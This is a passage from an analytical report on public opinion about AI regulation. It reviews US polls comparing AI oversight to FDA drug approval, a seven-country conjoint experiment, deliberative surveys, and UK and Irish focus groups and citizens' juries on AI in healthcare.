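Surveys like SARA could inform that decision but not settle it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), drawing on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, separates risk tolerance (how much risk a society will withstand) from a risk threshold (the level above which someone must act). The 94% is evidence about tolerance, whereas one in a billion is a threshold that an engineer can test a design against. AI companies currently set their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found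 no evidence that one developer it assessed had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable, and gave the company 0% on that criterion.

### Regulation "like pharmaceuticals"

American pollsters have mostly compared AI with medicines. The best-known recent result comes from a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI and 12% opposed strong regulation. About 73% also supported regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment", and 64% supported an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe.

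Respondents rated each approach separately, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and could also answer "neither support nor oppose" or "not sure", according to the full results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The approaches included "regulation like software" and unrestricted development as well as the three above. Respondents did not choose between drug-style oversight and self-regulation by the industry, although the institute's summary describes the public as "preferring" drug-style oversight.

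Respondents could support several approaches at once, and many did. "Regulation like software" came third, ahead of the pause, so at least 64% supported it. Since about 73% supported regulation like pharmaceuticals, at least 37% supported both, even though the rules for most software are far weaker than those for medicines. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, their most popular approach, so some must have supported both. Some respondents probably agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, a known weakness of questions that present one proposal at a time.

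"Slow, heavily regulated" also puts two ideas into one answer. One person might want a powerful regulator that approves good models quickly, and another might want companies to slow down without government involvement. Neither can answer accurately, and if both choose "somewhat support", they add to a majority for a policy that neither wants. Bryson Gillette could have separated the two ideas by asking each random quarter of the sample about a different combination of "slow" or "fast" development and "heavy" or "light" regulation. If 70% supported "fast, heavily regulated" development, the pace would hardly matter to people. If 40% did, much of the 73% would reflect support for slower development.

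The item about pharmaceuticals drew about as much support without the word "slow", so the majority for regulation probably doesn't depend on that word. This is only a partial check, because extensive testing also takes time.

The answers apply to advanced AI, and the same people might want lighter rules for a photo editor that uses AI. Before rating the approaches, respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and rated reasons not to develop them, including the potential extinction of humanity. The firm recruited respondents by text message and from a panel, and they answered online. It describes them all as randomly selected, but those from the panel had volunteered to join it.

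### Polls about an FDA for AI

In January 2023, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults by telephone whether they favoured having a federal agency regulate AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices". It found 55% in favour and 41% opposed, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

This seems to be the source of a different figure that still circulates, that 52% supported FDA-like pre-approval of certain AI systems in January 2022. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) gave that figure in a footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the AI Now Institute later reprinted it. But the footnote cites the Monmouth poll, so both the year and the percentage look like mistakes.

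Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put almost the same question to 2,444 people online in April 2023. After it adjusted the results to match the adult population, 70% said yes and 21% said no. The extra 15 points could reflect events between the two surveys, such as a widely publicised open letter calling for a pause in AI research. They could also reflect the move from telephone interviews to an opt-in online sample.

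Other polls that year asked about a federal agency without mentioning the FDA. Morning Consult's *The AI Regulations Backed by Both Democrats and Republicans* reported support for a new agency after Sam Altman recommended one to the Senate. A policy centre at Vanderbilt University asked 1,006 adults whether a federal agency should regulate the use of AI (VPA, 2023).

| Poll | Date | FDA named? | All adults in favour | Republicans in favour |
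|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll | January 2023 | Yes | 55% | 36% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Yes | 70% | – |
| Morning Consult | After May 2023 | No | 54% | 50% |
| VPA | September 2023 | No | 62% | 54% |

Mentioning the FDA has no consistent effect on total support in these polls. It may have reduced Republican support, since far fewer Republicans supported the agency in Monmouth's poll than in the two polls that didn't mention the FDA, while Democratic support varied much less (70%, 65% and 76%). But Monmouth's sample included only about 220 Republicans, so the margin of error for them is around 11 points, and the polls also differed in date and method.

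Support for an agency may be lower than support for rules, because a person can want rules and still not want another federal agency, or doubt that drug approval is the right model for a chatbot. Rethink Priorities cites a November 2022 poll in which 82% backed government regulation of AI, with no agency specified.

### FDA approval of an AI eye test

The FDA regulates some AI products as well as medicines, including software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, 2026) studied this software using a 2023 survey of 1,787 people on a probability-based panel. Of these, 982 read a scenario in which they had diabetes and their doctor used AI to check images of their eyes. They then rated, on a four-point scale, how true it was that FDA approval of the tool mattered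 to them.

About 43% answered "very true", 24% "fairly true", 21% "somewhat true" and 12% "not at all true". The study combines the top two answers to report that 67% considered approval important. Including "somewhat true" would raise the figure to 88%.

The 67% represents 658 of the 982 people who answered, and the sample did not match the country's population. The survey deliberately included extra Black and Hispanic respondents, and 55% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely to consider approval important and Democrats were more likely to, so the two imbalances affect the overall percentage in opposite directions.

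The study used logistic regression to estimate how each factor was related to the answer when the others stayed the same. It reports odds ratios, where odds are the number of people who consider approval important for each person who doesn't. If 75% of a group of Democrats consider approval important, their odds are 3 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.43 would make the odds for otherwise similar Republicans 3 × 0.43 = 1.29 to 1, or 56%.

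| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with the tool, per step on a four-point scale | 1.44 | 1.11–1.87 |
| Comfort with a hospital making it, per step | 1.60 | 1.25–2.05 |
| Comfort with a private company making it, per step | 1.38 | 1.09–1.76 |
| Trust in how organisations share health data, per step | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |
| Bachelor's degree, compared with high school or less | 1.64 | 1.02–2.62 |
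| Independents, compared with Democrats | 0.63 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Republicans, compared with Democrats | 0.43 | 0.30–0.60 |
| Hispanic, compared with White | 0.57 | 0.38–0.86 |
| Black, compared with White | 0.50 | 0.34–0.77 |

The researchers expected people who were comfortable with the tool to see less need for FDA approval, but those people were more likely to consider it important. One explanation in the study is that people use approval as a sign that a tool is safe and effective. If so, they may be comfortable with the tool partly because they assume the FDA has checked it.

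The positive relationships between the answers about comfort, trust and the FDA may also come from how people use rating scales. Respondents rated all of these statements from "not at all true" to "very true", and people who tend to choose high ratings would produce positive relationships between them whatever they thought about regulation. The study doesn't rule this out. It also has no comparison with an eye test that doesn't use AI, so perhaps 67% would also want FDA approval for an ordinary retinal camera.

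### A fair test of the comparison

Naming a familiar regulator in a survey question gives people something concrete to judge, though one person will think of years of clinical trials and another of food recalls. It also makes the proposal sound normal, because the country already does something similar. And it brings in people's feelings about the institution, which can shift without any change in their views of AI. For example, the FDA was under Joe Biden in 2023 but has been under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. since 2025. Briefing respondents before they answer can reduce misunderstandings but probably doesn't remove those feelings. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefed respondents this way in a survey about proposals to regulate deepfakes and potentially harmful AI decisions.

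SARA's aviation question mentioned a level of safety but not a regulator. Someone could want AI to be as safe as flying and still oppose an AI regulator like the FAA, perhaps because they think lawsuits or competition would work better.

To find out whether people accept the same oversight for AI as for older industries, a researcher would need to keep the rule fixed and vary only the product. The question could be: "Before a company sells a new [product], a government agency must review its safety tests and may refuse permission. This would delay new products by about a year. Do you support or oppose this rule?" Each respondent would see one product, chosen at random from an AI model, a medicine, an aircraft and a packaged food. Random assignment would make the four groups alike on average in their politics and in their tendency to agree with pollsters, so a difference in support larger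 than sampling error would be due to the product.

A survey could also randomly vary how it names the regulator, to separate people's reactions to the agency from their reactions to the rule. Half of each group would read "a government agency", and the other half would read the name of an existing one, such as the FDA.

Such a test needs a large sample. If support is about 70%, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two products takes

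(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,300 people per product,

or about 5,300 for all four, and more if the pollster has to weight the answers. Asking each person about every product would take fewer people, but respondents might then give matching answers in order to seem consistent.

The researcher would also have to decide whether to state how dangerous each product is. If the question leaves this out, any gap between answers about AI and medicines includes the effect of people's beliefs about the danger. If it gives the same risk for every product, any remaining gap comes from something else, such as unfamiliarity or distrust of the companies. Running both versions would help to show how much of the gap is due to perceived danger.

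None of the surveys above varied the industry at random, though someone may already have run such an experiment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer. It compared preferences for regulating AI in three areas of use, with respondents in seven countries. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority in all three areas, and the preference for safety was especially uniform. People may therefore have much the same priorities for quite different uses of AI, but a study of AI alone can't show whether they would have the same priorities for a new aircraft or a new drug.

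## How much cost and delay people accept in exchange for safety rules

Survey questions that mention a drawback of AI safety rules better measure what people would accept. Since 2025, several surveys have mentioned one, usually slower development, and clear majorities of Americans have still chosen the rules. The majorities are smaller when people have to choose between whole proposals. Few surveys state a price or a length of delay, so it is hard to tell how much of either people would accept.

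### Polls that mention slower development

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% favored maintaining the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

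The word "maintain" in the question probably increased support, because people tend to favour keeping what they think they already have, though the federal government had few binding AI rules in 2025. The question also combined safety with data security, and someone could care about data security without worrying about dangerous AI.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoided both problems. In September it asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes while 9% said no. When another question in the same poll mentioned no drawback, 91% called it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. The two questions differ in other ways, but the prospect of slower development doesn't seem to have put many people off. Support was no higher in *AI Safety Toplines*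 (2025), a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress whose question also mentioned no drawback. In that poll, 76% said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 12% said they shouldn't.

Many Americans accept delay in exchange for AI safety rules partly because they already want AI development to slow down, so they don't see the delay as a drawback. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

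In the same poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, but this can't fully explain why 86% accepted slower development in exchange for the standards. Even if all of that 53% supported the standards, the other 33 points must have come from the remaining 47%. So at least 70% of the people who didn't expect AI to harm them on balance also accepted slower development.

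More people would mind falling behind China. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted the rules, at least 59% must have wanted both. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that made registered voters choose. About eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a similar question in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) says a majority chose stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China, but doesn't give the percentages. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

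### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

When a poll asks about safety and speed in one sentence, some people may pick the answer that sounds more responsible. A conjoint experiment makes the trade-off less obvious by having respondents choose between two proposals at a time, with features that vary at random. Researchers then estimate from thousands of choices how much each feature matters. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm, used this method in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 members of online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US.

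The eight possible proposals differed in three ways. Each aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

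A computer assigned the features at random, so the safety and innovation proposals had the same mix of other features on average. If people chose safety proposals more often, their purpose must have been the reason.

People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety. They were 2.9 points more likely to choose one that gave authority to government rather than companies, with the same increase for international rather than national rules.

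The 12.5-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety when the two proposals had different purposes. The survey never showed two identical proposals, but in three-sevenths of the pairs both had the same purpose, so those choices could not reveal a preference for either purpose. In the other four-sevenths, the gap must have been about 22 points (12.5 ÷ (4/7)), which means that respondents chose safety over the other purpose by roughly 61% to 39%. By the same calculation, they preferred government to companies by only 5 points.

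A rule's purpose (safety or innovation) affected respondents' choices more than its developer and its scope (national or international) combined. Based on the sum of the estimated effects, people would choose a national safety rule developed by technology firms about 53% of the time, and an international innovation rule developed by governments about 47% of the time. Much of the political argument about AI, by contrast, is over who should make the rules.

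The 61% majority is far smaller than the 80% in Gallup's survey. The mix of countries explains a little of the difference, since the same calculation gives 65% for the United States alone. Careless answers may explain a little more, because people who click without reading pull every result towards 50%. About 39% of respondents failed a check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, but the preferences became only slightly stronger when Lundgren and Tallberg left these people out. A more likely reason is that both options in every pair were forms of regulation, so respondents could choose innovation without reducing the rules, which Gallup's question did not allow.

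The labels may also have favoured safety, because one purpose was for "people" and the other was for a technology. The gap might have been narrower if the second had been "people's access to new medicines and services". No proposal came with a price or a delay, so the experiment shows which aim people put first but not how much innovation they would give up for it.

Respondents also did not feel strongly about the differences between the eight combinations. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, the estimated average rating ranged from about 4.5 for the least popular combination to 4.8 for the most popular.

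The results varied a lot by country. Each figure below is the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people would choose a proposal:

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
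| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero at the usual 95% level.

The estimated preference for safety is close to zero in both China and India. The Chinese estimate is much more precise, with a margin of about 1.4 points either way, so any preference there is small. In India only 5% of the sample had little education, so the survey company gave some people up to 17 times the average weight to match the population. By the approximation used above for YouGov's polls, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as 300 equally weighted ones, and their preference could be anywhere from nothing to about 6 points. In both countries the preference became statistically significant when the researchers removed the weights.

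Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in the other six countries that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7, and had by far the strongest preference for government over companies. They seem to accept state control of AI whether its purpose is safety or growth. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India give more weight to economic growth, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Brazilians slightly preferred companies to government, but only for AI in the workplace. South Africans leaned the same way, also only for workplace AI, but by too little to rule out chance.

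The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among people who had none of these. This may be because the first group expects to gain more from new technology.

### Opinions after ten arguments

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, presented the case against regulation in much more detail. For the study, 1,202 adults from opt-in panels read a briefing about AI's benefits and harms. They read that a government can either act after a product has hurt someone or try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

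Respondents then read a proposal to regulate AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or cover for medical treatment. A new program of this kind could not go into general use until it passed tests run by the government or a government-verified third party. The tests would look for problems including illegal behaviour, weak security and unintended bias.

Next came five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, with an argument against always coming last. Respondents rated how convincing each one was. The arguments against included several real costs:

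- Testing would cost companies money, which they would pass on to consumers, and excessive caution would sacrifice many of AI's benefits (60% found this convincing).
- Companies can deal with risks faster than the government can (64%).
- Officials could build their own political bias into the tests and make AI worse at its job (69%).

Two of the arguments against the proposal, that existing law already covers the problem and that the market will solve it, convinced 62% and 59% of respondents. Each argument in favour convinced between 77% and 84%. In the final vote, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Among Republicans, 84% supported it, compared with 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

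Many of these people accepted that the tests would have drawbacks. At least 48% (69 plus 79, minus 100) found the argument about biased officials convincing but still favoured the tests. This is better evidence of acceptance than majority support among people who have never heard an objection. However, respondents readily called arguments convincing. At least 43% said this of both the first argument in favour and the direct reply to it.

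Before voting, respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Seventy percent rated it above 5. Since 79% then favoured it, at least 9% of the sample voted for a proposal they considered no better than tolerable.

The vote also varied by income, with 72% support among people with incomes below $30,000 and 87% among those with incomes above $150,000. Poorer people may have worried more about higher prices, but they may also differ in other ways, such as how much they trust the government. The questionnaire gave no figure for the price increase, so the results can't show whether worry about prices explains the gap.

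According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 78% also supported government audits of AI programs already in use. People were therefore about as willing to have AI checked before release, like a medicine, as to have it inspected afterwards, like a food factory. Opinion had hardly changed since March 2024, 17 months earlier, when 81% favoured testing before release and 77% favoured audits.

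### Eight versions of the question

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares answers to eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI and finds majorities for oversight in all of them:

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
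| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

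The institute attributes the range from 59% to 78% to framing, but the questions differ in the policies they describe as well as in wording. The same people also answered every question and may have tried to be consistent. A cleaner test would describe one policy in eight ways, each to a different random group.

The report also says that its central questions included the counterargument, but the question that produced the 78% did not. Its full wording, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), mentions no drawback of regulation. The only alternative it offers, which few people would choose, is to put all legal responsibility on users and none on the companies that make the models.

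The question about new drugs is fairer because it begins with a warning that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation. Its result, 68% to 20%, is close to the 65% to 19% for the question about formal safety review, which also included a warning about red tape but didn't mention drugs. The comparison with medicines therefore made little or no difference. The lowest figure, 59%, came from a question that included critics' warning that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow AI development.

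Support was lower still for working with other countries on shared standards, like those for nuclear technology or aviation safety, which the institute did not include in the eight proposals. On this question, 55% were in favour and 26% against. Its wording included opponents' warnings about foreign influence over American companies and about China continuing without restrictions. Concrete drawbacks seem to reduce support, but it did not fall below half in any of the institute's questions.

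Voters preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Most people who wanted AI companies controlled were apparently unwilling to give up further progress in exchange.

### What people pay for safety in food, medicines and air travel

None of these surveys asked people to make the same trade-off for a medicine, an aircraft or a packaged food. Much of the evidence about what people will give up for safety in those industries comes from how they behave, which makes it hard to compare with opinions about AI.

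For food, economists have used auctions to measure how much people will pay for safety. In experiments published in 1995, Dermot Hayes and colleagues had volunteers bid real money to exchange an ordinary meal for one with a much lower risk of food poisoning. The volunteers were willing to pay about 70 cents more per meal. But their bids for protection against different germs didn't closely follow the risks the researchers described, so they were probably paying for a general sense of safety. People who support AI rules without knowing the size of the danger may also want a general sense of safety.

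The closest parallel for medicines is a question the Pew Research Center asked Americans in September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Seventy-eight percent worried more that a vaccine would be approved too fast, before anyone had fully established its safety and effectiveness, and 20% worried more that approval would be too slow. The majority for caution was about as large as in Gallup's AI question, at a time when every month of delay did obvious harm. But the question concerned one vaccine, for healthy people, shortly before a presidential election.

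People dying of a disease have more to lose from waiting for new drugs. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency began allowing accelerated approval of drugs for serious illnesses, based on early signs of benefit, while the company continues its trials.

The best evidence for air travel concerns security. American airports began screening all checked baggage at different times after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used these differences in timing to estimate that the screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. Most travellers accepted the inconvenience, but a noticeable minority didn't make the trip or travelled another way.

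Every airline must be certified, so passengers can't choose a cheaper flight without certification, and their tickets don't show what it costs. Their continued flying shows that they tolerate the total price, but not that they would pay for each safety rule if they had the choice. Americans can choose to buy dietary supplements, which companies can sell without FDA approval, and millions do. Some of those buyers presumably also support strict testing of medicines.

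Seventy cents a meal, 78% of a sample and 6% of passengers have no common unit, so they can't show whether people would pay more for safe AI than for safe food or flights. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both the product and the price, for example by telling some people that a safety rule would add $1 to the product's monthly cost and others $5 or $20. Australia's SARA survey did something similar with time, asking about delays of 10 and 50 years, but only for AI.

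### Whether the support is soft

One objection to these majorities is that their support for regulating AI may be weak. If people tell a pollster they want regulation but vote on other issues, politicians can safely ignore them.

Polls before the midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that Americans considered AI regulation important. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In May, 40% of registered voters had called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).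 But calling regulation urgent, like supporting it, requires no sacrifice, and a voter who does so can still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

Voters who cared strongly about AI had no easy way to vote on it. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling the issue, although 67% disapproved of Donald Trump's performance on it. Claims Journal reported that many candidates from both parties were campaigning against AI expansion. Where both candidates in a race took that position, the result was almost no evidence of how much their voters cared about AI.

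AI also entered the campaign mostly through issues other than safety testing. Claims Journal attributes its prominence to fears of job losses and to data centres' effects on local communities, including higher electricity prices. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. The objection is therefore partly right. AI had become an election issue, but that doesn't show that pre-market approval had. A better measure would be how many voters name AI safety, without prompting, as a reason for their choice.

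Few people base their vote on AI regulation, but this matters less for whether the public would accept AI rules once they existed than for whether a government could pass them against organised opposition. Hardly anyone bases their vote on aircraft certification or food inspection either, and both continue because few people want to abolish them.

Support could also collapse under criticism. The Maryland survey is evidence against this, since 79% of respondents still favoured testing after being given five arguments against it. But those arguments came from a neutral questionnaire, and a campaign by a party leader might reduce support more, given how quickly opinion about food regulation shifted around the 2024 election.

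### The cost of delay

Ross Marchand objects to an "FDA for AI" on the grounds that fearful regulators delay useful products, which is also a common criticism of drug approval. The objection matters for public support because the public sees the benefits of caution more clearly than the harm done by delay. People harmed by a dangerous drug that the FDA approved can be identified, but if the FDA spends an extra year testing a good drug, it is hard to tell who died waiting, and their families may never know that a treatment could have existed.

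The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose a product would save B lives a year, a review delays it by T years, and there is a probability p that the review prevents a failure that would kill H people. The delay saves lives on average only if

p × H > B × T.

If a product would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year for a safety review means that 1,000 people die whom it would have saved. A review with a 1% chance of preventing 50,000 deaths would save 500 lives on average, which is too few to justify the delay. If the chance were 3%, the review would save 1,500 lives on average and the delay would be justified.

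The American polls on AI give respondents none of these four numbers. "Even if it slows down AI development" could mean a delay of a month or a decade, to a cancer treatment or to a better way of making advertisements. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll is therefore not enough to refute the critics. The Maryland survey comes closer because respondents were warned that they could lose many of AI's possible benefits, but they weren't told which benefits or who would miss out.

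Support for AI regulation might well fall if the losses it caused became specific. The AIDS activists knew which drugs they were waiting for, whereas few people can name an AI product that a regulator would keep from them. The drawbacks voters could see before the midterms, such as electricity bills and threatened jobs, came from building AI quickly, so they gave people a reason to want more regulation. The drawbacks of regulation would become visible only after it had delayed something people wanted.

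Evidence conflicts on whether young adults, who have the longest time to benefit from AI, mind such delays most. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters, and these younger voters were the least worried age group. AP-NORC, however, found that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60. The institute's use of opt-in panels may explain some of the difference.

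## What people say in focus groups and public deliberation

Focus groups and public deliberations can show how people reason about AI regulation, because participants explain their answers and raise points that a questionnaire leaves out. A focus group is a moderated discussion of an hour or two, usually with no more than about a dozen people. In a deliberation, such as a citizens' jury, people hear from experts, discuss a question over several sessions and agree on recommendations.

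Participants in Britain and Ireland have repeatedly asked for an independent AI regulator. Much of what they want it to do already happens for medicines and aircraft, but participants seldom make that comparison in the published accounts.

### Juries and workshops on AI in healthcare

In March and April 2026, the polling company Ipsos ran three workshops, online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, for the Health Foundation, a charity. The charity was the research partner of a commission that advises Britain's medicines regulator. The commission counted 75 participants and Ipsos counted 78. The participants broadly reflected the UK population, though none of the venues was in Scotland or Northern Ireland. Experts briefed them, and they looked at real uses of AI and several ways of regulating it before drawing up principles.

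Accuracy was participants' highest priority for AI in health care, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* (2026). They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as a clinician who had enough time. They wanted clinicians to oversee AI, particularly in diagnosis, and regulators to monitor it after release and step in if problems emerged. They valued shorter waits for treatment, but only once they could be sure of accuracy and oversight. They would accept lighter requirements for administrative software. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care*, describe this as support for AI conditional on strong safeguards.

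Workshops like these can miss some groups, so the charity coalition National Voices held three more online in March. Voluntary organisations recruited 26 people: 11 aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. The participants discussed AI that writes up consultations, sorts and books patients, or helps to diagnose them. National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* (2026) summarises what they wanted.

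In the *Research Engagement Report* (2026) of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, all three groups put safety ahead of innovation and wanted AI checked before use and monitored afterwards. People with a learning disability set firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions. The carers disagreed among themselves about how much speed they would give up for reassurance.

Juries in Australia and Ireland reached similar conclusions. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports on a jury of 30 Australians who were asked under which circumstances, "if any", AI should detect or diagnose disease. The Sortition Foundation sent random invitations and chose jurors to match the population on gender, age, ancestry, education and location. The jurors welcomed such uses if strong governance was in place.

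The Irish jury's 24 members met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. They called for strong legislation and thought AI should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Citizens’ jury calls for regulation in AI for healhcare* (2025) reported that they also wrote to ministers asking for an independent regulator and a commissioner for AI.

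Participants have also asked for independent oversight of AI outside healthcare. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) reviewed surveys, nine deliberations, and six studies based on interviews or focus groups, and found a consistent demand for regulation with "teeth". In one of those deliberations, members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council wanted an independent body to oversee technologies such as facial recognition, and penalties in proportion to the seriousness of a breach.

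### The comparisons that people volunteer

*UK Compass* (2026), by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, quotes participants at length. Diffusion held five focus groups on Zoom in April 2026, with 48 people from across the UK who each received £50 for two hours. A recruitment firm used a questionnaire to fill each of four groups with people who had a similar outlook on AI, such as being alarmed by it. The fifth group consisted of women in marginal constituencies who were thinking of leaving Labour.

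One man, identified by the pseudonym Gary, wanted AI-made images to carry a notice "like a packet of cigarettes", which the government would enforce "like with food labels". He wanted the state to enforce a label, but not necessarily to test AI before release. Cigarettes carry warnings because they are dangerous, but they stay on sale, and food labels help people choose between products that mostly needed no regulator's approval. Gary reviews cases for a medical regulator, so he has probably thought about enforcement more than most people.

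Deepak, a senior engineer, described something closer to aviation regulation. He wanted a regulator to require specific tests, make companies report incidents publicly and order a system withdrawn after verified harm. Aviation regulators do much the same when they certify designs, collect incident reports and ground a type of aircraft. But the study's lead author, not Deepak, seems to have made the explicit comparison with aviation safety.

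Warnings that humans could lose control of AI reminded Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, of "the year 2000", when many people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Her comparison suggests less need for regulation, but programmers spent years correcting software before that date, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

In the Health Foundation's workshops, participants compared AI with a clinician. The comparison makes sense because the software does part of a clinician's job, but it suggests a different kind of regulation from that used for medicines. Regulators usually judge a new medicine against a placebo or an existing treatment. They require doctors to complete training, exams and a period of supervised work before practising, and can later withdraw their licences.

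The commission made a similar comparison in September 2026, when it recommended the equivalent of "L-plates", the signs that learner drivers display in Britain. A new AI model would work under close supervision until its performance justified fuller authorisation. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* presents the recommendations as a direct response to the public's views. The L-plate proposal does not fully match those views, because participants wanted accuracy before speed, and a new model would be helping to treat patients while it was still being evaluated. Participants might accept that if the supervision were close enough.

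Organisations seem more likely than participants to compare AI with planes, food and medicines together. The Ada Lovelace Institute made this comparison in its 2023 review, but noted that the studies it covered had not necessarily asked about "safety". Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, repeated the comparison in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. When the survey for *UK Compass* asked people to explain AI to a friend in their own words, they most often described it as a kind of brain or body (24%) or as a machine (22%).

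That question was about what AI is, though, and someone who pictures a brain may still want AI regulated like a drug. Participants may also have mentioned planes or medicines more often than the published accounts suggest, since researchers quote only a few minutes of many hours of discussion.

### Testing, appeals and liability

People who compare AI with a familiar product may assume that someone tested the AI before it went on sale, that a public body will deal with complaints, and that someone is liable if it causes harm. In the focus groups, professionals who already worked with AI doubted that all of these assumptions were true.

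Helen, a GP in Bristol, described a trainee who had put a patient's blood results into ChatGPT without asking anyone. Helen could think of five parties who might be responsible if the trainee had acted on a wrong answer: the trainee, herself as supervisor, the consultant, OpenAI and the NHS trust. "Nobody has a clean answer to that question," she said. For medicines, there is at least a convention that a British doctor may prescribe a drug for a purpose outside its licence but takes on extra responsibility by doing so.

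Members of the public and other interested people also raised liability in the 180 questions they sent in for an open online meeting that the National Commission held in May 2026. Many of the questions were about who would be accountable for errors and how AI would be monitored once it was in use. The people who sent them had chosen to take part, so they were probably more concerned than most.

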